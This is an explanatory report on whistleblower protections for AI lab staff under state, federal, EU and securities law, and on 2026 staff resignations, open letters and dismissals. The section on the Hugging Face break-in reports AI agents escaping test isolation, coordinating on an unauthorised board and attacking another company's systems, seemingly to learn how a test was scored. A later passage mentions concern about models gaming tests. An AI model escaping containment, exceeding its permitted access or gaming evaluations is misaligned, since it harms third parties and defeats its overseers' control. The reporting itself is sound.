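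Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. Since January 2025, its general whistleblower act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger, as well as reports of illegality. An engineer who trains models and worries about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be better protected in a lab's New York or Chicago office than at its San Francisco headquarters.

### The federal bill

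The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would remove many of these differences. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country, whatever their job.

Under the bill, staff could report three kinds of problem: a violation of federal law in developing or using AI, a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, and a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system. A warning about weak security, such as the one William Saunders gave the Senate about OpenAI in 2024, would qualify even if nobody could show that the weakness was illegal. Staff could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with power to act, but the bill does not cover disclosures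 to the press.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury trial. A worker who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so the company could not force her into private arbitration first.

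Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to amend it. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This probably overstates the burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She could therefore be wrong about the company's response and still win. But the company's lawyers could argue over the phrase for years, and it seems to add little to the bill.

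Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill would miss many outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. It would not cover a researcher whose organisation tests a lab's models without payment from the lab, even though she may be the first to notice that the lab has misreported her results. They would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI law, threats to a worker's visa, and lost equity, the last because courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as pay.

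The bill has not yet passed the Senate. Twenty-two groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the bill's support from both parties gives it a reasonable chance whichever party is in control.

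### Whether Anthropic's draft would displace state protections

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would also require developers to maintain whistleblower protections. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the same three subjects. Neither source lists state whistleblower law, so the draft does not appear to override SB 53's whistleblower chapter directly.

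The draft federal bill could still weaken the chapter indirectly. SB 53 protects reports that a company has broken the state's transparency rules, and the draft would displace most of those rules. A covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger. Protection for other staff would depend largely on whether the federal bill created equivalent duties. California's general statute also protects reports of federal violations, so an engineer could report a breach of a federal disclosure rule as she can now report a breach of the state one, but she would have fewer violations to report if the federal rule was weaker.

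Anthropic told Reuters that its draft AI safety bill reflected proposals it had already published, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Critics objected strongly, and thezvi wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft would pre-empt state law more strongly than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

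The FRONTIER Act raises the same problem, because its original text would also stop states from requiring risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed on 19 November to let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author had not agreed to her changes by the start of December.

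### The European Union

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and each member state implements it through its own law. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers far more people than SB 53 does, including employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues who help someone report.

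To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it is not strictly unlawful. This matters for AI because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a company could run an assessment but ignore what it found.

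Workers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. As OpenAI's European policy states, they can sometimes also go to the media, for instance if an authority has not acted within three months (six in complicated cases). They may reveal trade secrets when necessary to expose the breach.

Under the directive, once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. This is easier for her than in California, where she must first show that the report contributed to the harm. National law determines how much compensation she gets, and the directive offers no reward.

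The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People connected with a model's developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool too. But if her employer dismissed her, the AI Office would have no power to protect her, and she probably could not rely on the EU's whistleblower directive, because California law would normally govern her job.

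### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, went public in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company have had public shareholders for years.

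A company that lists its shares comes under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. The section protects employees who tell a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. An employee has only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the company cannot force her into arbitration. If she wins, she can get her job back, her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs.

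In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors. Before Congress amended the law in 2010, officials had often interpreted it narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Officials could interpret a new AI statute narrowly too if Congress defines "employee" carelessly.

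Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect an employee who says only that a model is dangerous, because she has not reported fraud. Her warning may count as a report of fraud if the company told investors that its tests of the model had found no serious problem and she knows of a test that found one. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace its work for "as long as is necessary" to be confident in safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Courts usually treat such general promises as too vague to count as fraud. A specific claim in a share prospectus, such as that the company completes a certain test before every release, is much easier to prove false.

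The SEC also rewards a person whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million, paying her between 10% and 30% of what it collects. If it collected $50 million, she would receive between $5 million and $15 million, which could exceed the equity she had put at risk. These rewards were available before any lab listed, since private companies can defraud investors too. The anonymous OpenAI staff who complained to the SEC in 2024 relied on the same programme. But a listed company has to make many more statements to investors, any of which might be false.

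The chance of a reward is small. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites SEC figures for the 2024 financial year, when the agency received about 24,980 tips and 47 people received an award. Two people sent in more than half of the tips, so the odds are better than they look. Still, an employee thinking of giving up her career could not sensibly count on the money.

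SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules, but the employee who reported it gets no share. The federal bill would not pay a reward either, though Legal 500 points out that the False Claims Act sometimes does when a company has defrauded the government. That might apply if an AI developer lied about a model's safety to win a defence contract.

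### Three people and one withheld result

Suppose a large, privately held lab in San Francisco finds in testing that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon. It releases the model anyway and leaves the result out of the public summary that SB 53 requires. The law allows a lab to redact details for public safety if it describes and justifies the redaction, but this lab does neither. An evaluator on the lab's safety team, an engineer who trains its models and a self-employed contractor all find out.

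| Person | Whom they may tell | Does the law bar retaliation? | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | The attorney general, other government agencies, managers, and colleagues with power to act | Yes, under SB 53 and the general statute | Lost pay and other damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and a temporary court order |
| Training engineer | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | Yes, under the general statute, if she reasonably believes the omission is illegal | Much the same |
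| Self-employed contractor | Nobody with clear protection under either statute | Probably not, unless a court decides that he is really an employee | Perhaps money owed under his contract |

The engineer is protected only if omitting the result broke the law. If the company had published the result in full and released the model anyway, as its safety framework permitted, she would have a danger to report but no violation, and the general statute would not protect her. The evaluator could still rely on SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger.

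If the lab were publicly traded and had also misled shareholders about its testing, the evaluator and the engineer would gain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. The contractor's protection would be less certain, because *Lawson* concerned a contractor's employees, and he works for himself. All three could send a tip to the SEC and might earn a reward.

The contractor would benefit most from the federal bill, which would give him the same rights as the other two. The engineer could also gain a lot. If she earned $400,000 a year and spent eighteen months out of work, she would lose $600,000 in pay, and under the bill she would receive $1.2 million plus interest. But if she also forfeited $2 million of unvested equity, a court might not count it as pay, which would leave her worse off than if she had kept quiet.

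If the three worked in the EU instead, and the lab's conduct breached the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive would protect all of them. In California, none would have clear protection for taking the result to a newspaper or to METR. METR's contacts with staff became an issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

Very few AI employees have tested these laws in court, so most of the evidence on what happens to whistleblowers comes from other industries. Beri and Baker took public lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit, and randomly selected thirty cases from 1970 onwards. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to record 58 facts about it. The selected cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from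 15 industries.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Most were in mid-level or executive jobs, with an average age of 45. Half first raised the matter internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside the organisation. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years.

Between 57% and 67% of the thirty whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases where the facts are unclear. At least six were wrongly dismissed and at least four received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half, though it helped a few, such as Erin Brockovich, who won $2.5 million and became a well-known campaigner.

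At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. A third had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them a reward. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

These figures describe famous whistleblowers who succeeded. The lists leave out people who gave up, people nobody believed, and most of those who stayed anonymous, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Retaliation probably helps make a case famous, which would push the rate up. The sample is also so small that, even if the lists were representative, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The finding that people complain internally before going outside the organization is more reliable, because larger studies have found it too.

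Their ten recommendations are for a government office that would handle tips about the AI industry. It should pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties, possibly more than the SEC's 10–30%, because AI staff have so much to lose. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. Penalties should be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. The office should also accept anonymous tips, protect people's identities and have enough staff to read what it receives. Critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people for tens of thousands of tips a year. Other recommendations cover a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face threats, publicity and training, public endorsements to build trust, and advice for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

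Some of this applies well to AI labs. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act held back at least 40% of the people in the sample, and AI insiders have described both worries. The case for rewards is harder to apply, because rewards work when there is a clear offence and a large penalty to share, as in financial fraud. Under SB 53, a 30% share of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, less than many lab researchers earn in a year. A danger that breaks no rule would bring no penalty at all. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces this problem back to the people who demanded a right to warn in 2024. Protection from dismissal can cover a danger that breaks no rule, as New York's general statute already does.

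## The resignations and staff letters of 2026

Few of the staff who spoke out in 2026 accused their employers of breaking a law, so the new statutes would have done little to help them. They resigned in public, wrote for newspapers or signed open letters. By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also saying that AI development should slow down, which made it harder to tell a staff protest from company policy.

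### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February (Pring, 2026, *Anthropic AI safety researcher says "world is in peril"*). He told his colleagues that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just from AI or biological weapons. He planned to study poetry. In the passage closest to a complaint about the company, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Briefly, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*).

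Readers can check almost none of Sharma's account, because he did not describe any decision that went wrong. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. But Sharma wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, so he may not have been accusing Anthropic of anything unusual.

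Later that month Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports. Sharma never said that he had this change in mind.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI on the day Sharma posted his letter. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT the same day. She explained why she left in the New York Times two days later. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on what they say could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She did not object to all advertising. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published rules, but thought the income would give the company a growing reason to weaken them,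 as she believed had happened at Facebook.

People outside OpenAI can check much of Hitzig's argument. Anyone can read the company's advertising rules and see whether they change. A researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers. Her claim that OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to maximise engagement is harder to test, because it depends on what the company's teams are trying to achieve when they adjust the product.

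OpenAI continued with the advertisements. Hitzig's essay also suited Anthropic, a competitor that had just run television commercials mocking advertising in chatbots. This doesn't weaken her argument, but it is a reason to judge it on the evidence rather than on who welcomed it.

### The letter on the Pentagon dispute

In the same month, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and kill people without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to agree.

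Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which said the Pentagon was trying to win over each company by making it fear that the others would agree first. They asked their leaders to put aside their rivalry with Anthropic and refuse the same two uses. Google staff had learned from Project Maven that a competitor can take over work their employer gives up, and the signatories were trying to prevent that this time.

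By the deadline more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed, some of them anonymously. A few days later the total was close to 900, with about 800 from Google and roughly 100 from OpenAI, which had a much smaller workforce. Far more Google employees, 4,000, had signed the Maven letter.

The companies did not stand together. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Sam Altman said kept to the same two limits. Critics replied that the wording still allowed any lawful use. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and added an explicit ban on deliberate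 domestic surveillance.

It is unclear how much the staff contributed to that amendment. Altman was also facing angry customers, and some were switching to Anthropic's Claude. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March, after the amendment, because she thought the company had announced the deal before settling its safeguards.

More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then supported Anthropic in a court brief, acting in a personal capacity. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, mainly because they appeared to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. The brief probably played a small part in that decision. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order against the company.

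### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Between 11 and 13 July agents escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

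METR later examined the company's records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent is a running copy of a model, so some reports of the incident mention one or two models and others mention hundreds of agents.

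About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained access to real computer systems during tests, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Staff who warned about losing control of AI had mostly been describing something that might happen, but now they could point to an attack on another company. That company had disclosed the attack before OpenAI did.

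### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, describes a narrower request concerning automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

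The signatories wanted the government to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary, but they were not asking anyone to stop. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. If two labs agreed privately to delay their models, they might break competition law, and each would have trouble checking that the other was keeping its word.

Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300. Both articles appeared in the second week of September, but people had kept signing the letter, and the lower figure probably dates from its launch. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

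Signing the letter was hardly dissent, and an OpenAI researcher who signed took little risk. The employer endorsed the letter, the people in charge also signed it, and it asked someone else to act. If 1,300 employees had asked OpenAI to cancel a particular training run, their signatures would have been much better evidence of what they were prepared to risk.

Still, the letter may have helped critics inside the labs. An employee who argues for a delay can now cite a position her company has taken in public, and it would be awkward to punish her for repeating it. Signing was also riskier for people whose employers had not endorsed the letter. And since the signers demanded government action, the companies' support probably made the letter more persuasive in Washington than a protest against the companies would have been.

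The letter's effect on the labs is doubtful. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern among staff. But both were investigating break-ins by their own models, which would have been reason enough to pause. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August, about a month after the letter, it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable release at the time.

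### Jacob Coxon's charges

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Unlike Sharma and Jan Leike, who were safety specialists, Coxon worked on making models more capable.

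Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

He criticised the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. Outsiders cannot easily check the charge against OpenAI, because it concerns what thousands of people think. The charge against Anthropic needs much less inside evidence, since the company's founders have argued from the beginning that it is better for a careful company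 to be at the frontier.

Coxon thinks this argument is arrogant. He argues that a private company should not decide on such a gamble by itself, according to a translation of his whole thread in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. He suggests that rushing to make superintelligence safe before a rival builds it would be justified only if one were extraordinarily confident that no better course existed.

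He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought colleagues sometimes used excessive fears about OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article relaying his Wall Street Journal interview, adds that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

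Coxon is therefore criticizing Anthropic for taking part in the race at all. Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning could agree with nearly everything he reported and still think the company was acting responsibly.

According to the Turkish translation, Coxon was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down together, since incidents like the one at Hugging Face had made this more feasible. He thought preventing a global race might take more drastic measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to ask themselves whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without properly understanding its mind, and whether to stay quiet or use the moment to demand different conditions. He disclosed no trade secrets, so a confidentiality agreement would have done little to stop him from saying this.

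He almost certainly posted on Tuesday, 8 September. MPR News and The Next Web give Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) has late Tuesday. Nolan's article in Fortune gives Monday, but a separate Fortune article dates the post to 8 September.

### Colleagues agree, and Anthropic answers

People who still worked at Anthropic openly supported Coxon, whereas earlier departures had mostly left outsiders to weigh one person's word against a company's. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

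Hubinger agreed with Coxon less than many readers assumed. His ten years run to 2036, while the end of the decade in Coxon's post is about 2030. He also said that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and that he worried about what AI systems might become once they helped build their successors. He kept his job, so he evidently did not agree that leaving was the right response.

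Nolan compares his estimate with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. But the survey set no deadline, and someone who puts the risk above 10% within ten years is considerably more worried than someone who puts it at 10% over all future time.

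Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff tend to worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep the companies building regardless. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

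Anthropic did not dispute anything they said about the danger. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about unprecedented risks. The spokesperson cited the company's tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Anthropic also said it favoured a "lawful, verifiable" way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models.

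This answers the charge of irresponsibility reasonably well if the question is whether Anthropic takes more care than other companies, but it doesn't address Hubinger's point about the missing plan. The Responsible Scaling Policy was also a weaker defence than it would have been a year earlier, because in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause.

### What Coxon gave up, and what he kept

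Axios reported that Coxon "gave up his equity" by leaving Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and by his account employees had to stay for six before any of their equity vested. He gave up shares he would have earned by staying two more months, but he had no vested equity to lose. As he pointed out, this meant he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI in 2024.

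Coxon kept his vested equity in OpenAI. In November he urged slower AI development in a discussion with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford, as Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. Reich asked why he had not given up the shares. Coxon said he liked money and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. Soon afterwards he pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted on 19 November. Coxon has not disclosed how much it is worth.

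Coxon left Anthropic too soon to own any of its equity. He held OpenAI equity while he criticised both companies, and promised to give it away about ten weeks after he resigned. The OpenAI shares were a fair reason for Reich to question him, but they gave Coxon no obvious motive for his warning, since he was at least as critical of OpenAI as of Anthropic and was asking for a slowdown that could lower the value of both.

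At Stanford, Coxon also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He wasn't convinced he was having more impact outside than he would have had by staying and doing safety research, and he might go back to a lab, though in September he had said he was leaving the industry altogether. His doubt is reasonable, because Hubinger, who stayed, made an admission about the missing plan that was more specific than anything in Coxon's own posts.

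### What followed Coxon's posts

Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's explanation of his resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter about one million. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's message was not new and that more senior people had said similar things.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to the public mood. In early 2026, opinion in the United States turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them quickly was a good thing. Coxon credited timing, telling Wired that the recent escapes from test environments had made people pay attention. Lichtenberg adds that a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no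 evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Geoffrey Hinton.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, wrote to the heads of the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development calling for a treaty on superintelligence. These statements probably would not have come that week without Coxon's posts. Other statements had separate origins. Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause AI development, and an Associated Press report in Fortune also cited Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who urged countries that week to put in place "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

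Four days after Coxon posted, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs and for coordination on the speed of development. Altman, Elon Musk and other technology leaders agreed with him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Given the timing, Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared or how many people read it, but there is little reason to think that he changed Amodei's mind. Amodei had said at Davos in January that AI was progressing too fast, and his company had endorsed the staff letter in July. The essay's title also closely resembles the letter's.

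### October and November

Former staff continued to speak out that autumn. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, and recently departed lab employees were among the witnesses. A city council has little power over how a California company trains its models, but people who testify in public must answer questions, unlike people who post on X. David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI, published an essay that month about the company's culture. The hearing and the essay came at about the time OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

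In November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted the companies could safely release the models they were developing. Unlike Coxon, her sources gave their warnings anonymously, so readers had to rely on her judgement of who they were and how much they knew.

The concern in Mills's report is at least partly testable, unlike an estimate of the chance of extinction. If a lab releases one of these models, it will normally publish test results, and outside researchers can look for the hidden reasoning and gaming of tests that worried her sources. A delay would be consistent with their doubts, but it could also have commercial reasons. By the start of December, Congress had not passed a law on the release of such models.

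### The sceptics' case

Some critics find the warnings too vague to be useful. Gizmodo observed that Coxon had revealed nothing hidden, which he acknowledged himself. An article in Fortune complained that the public had heard another prophecy of doom and still didn't know what to do about it. That criticism fits Sharma's letter, but it is less fair to Coxon, who proposed agreements between labs and perhaps a temporary ban, and it hardly applies to Hitzig. Some of the vagueness comes from confidentiality agreements, which prevent people from disclosing the test results that would make their warnings precise.

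The numbers deserve more suspicion than the other claims, because there are no past cases to check a figure like 10% against. The Next Web stresses that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the risk close to zero. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is much more useful, because the company could disprove it by publishing one.

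Sceptics can also argue that the people who speak are unrepresentative. Someone who resigns over safety is more worried than the colleagues who stay, and reporters look for worried people. Two dozen anonymous sources are a tiny fraction of the thousands of people these companies employ. *Pacing the Frontier* had far more signatories, but someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could still sign a request for better tools.

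Agreement from current staff weakens this objection but does not remove it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had not resigned, but all three work on safety, and people usually choose that work because they are already concerned. Marks's remark that senior employees worry most would be a strong reply if accurate, since senior people tend to know more and have more money at stake, but it is only his impression. An anonymous survey of all of a lab's staff, with a published response rate, would be better evidence than any number of resignations.

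The last objection is that talk of extinction is good publicity. A company whose product might overpower humanity sounds like a good investment, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Jones mentioned claims of "marketing hype" in his letter, but thought governments should act either way. A related worry is that government limits on AI development could protect the leading companies from newer competitors. This worry applies most directly to a letter that two of those companies endorsed.

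Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and there is good evidence that he was sincere. He gave up equity that would have vested two months later, in a company that was about to list its shares. Hubinger's posts are also unlikely to have been marketing, because saying that a company has no plan for its main technical problem rarely attracts investors.

But an employee can be sincere and still help to sell the product, so the critics don't need to show that the staff are lying. The warnings at least did not frighten investors away, since Anthropic's shares rose by a third when trading opened in November. The companies' actions when caution costs them money are more informative. OpenAI paused some training in the summer, but it began training a more powerful model while *Pacing the Frontier* was still collecting signatures.

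## Dismissals of staff who had raised safety concerns

Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least five people who had raised objections about security or safety. It gave other reasons each time and denied that their objections had played any part. Jacob Coxon could explain why he left Anthropic because he made the decision himself, but dismissed employees can only repeat what their managers told them and guess at the rest.

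### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, according to The Indian Express, he shared it with some of the directors after a hacker had broken into OpenAI and stolen information on GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

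OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. He said that human resources had formally warned him for taking the security memo to the board. The alleged leak was a different document, about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. By his account, this was normal practice and he had removed the sensitive details first. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

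OpenAI told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with how he described its security. Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it contained a secret and whether the memo counted against him. The planning date was hardly a secret, since OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that it wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. Aschenbrenner is the only public source for what was said at the dismissal meeting, but if his account is accurate, the memo contributed to the decision even if the leak was real.

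### Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister was the OpenAI vice-president in charge of product policy, the rules on how people may use the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. She feared that it would harm users, that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak, and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

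OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Nobody disputes that she voiced opposition or that OpenAI gave this reason for dismissing her, but the discrimination charge itself is disputed, and outsiders have almost no evidence to judge it by. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish a personnel complaint, because the colleague has a right to privacy too.

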